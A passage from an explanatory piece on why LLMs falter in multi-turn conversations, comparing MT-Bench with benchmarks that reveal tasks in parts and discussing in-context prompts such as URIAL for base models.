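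The models evidently had the mathematical ability all along. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem is a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not a lack of ability.

The tests that produced these gaps measure different skills from MT-Bench, so the gaps shouldn't be equated with a drop in second-turn scores on MT-Bench.

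| Test | Early messages | Last message | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A complete request | A new request, often about the first answer | Follow-ups against opening questions |
| Graf and colleagues' benchmark | Complete, related requests | A complete request that needs no history | The same request in a conversation and alone |
| Tasks revealed in parts | An incomplete request and some details | The last missing detail | The same task in several messages and in one |

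On MT-Bench, the assistant should answer the opening question fully, because the question includes all the information needed. When a user reveals a task in parts, answering the first message fully is often the mistake that makes the conversation fail. The other two tests also give the model the same task in both conditions, while MT-Bench compares different questions. A 39% drop in task performance therefore can't be compared with a fall of 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

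None of these studies tested a base model with an in-context prompt on tasks revealed in parts. URIAL would probably do badly on such tasks, since the assistant in its examples immediately answers or refuses every request, without asking for missing details. Askell and colleagues' older prompt, in which the assistant sometimes asks a clarifying question, would be a better starting point.
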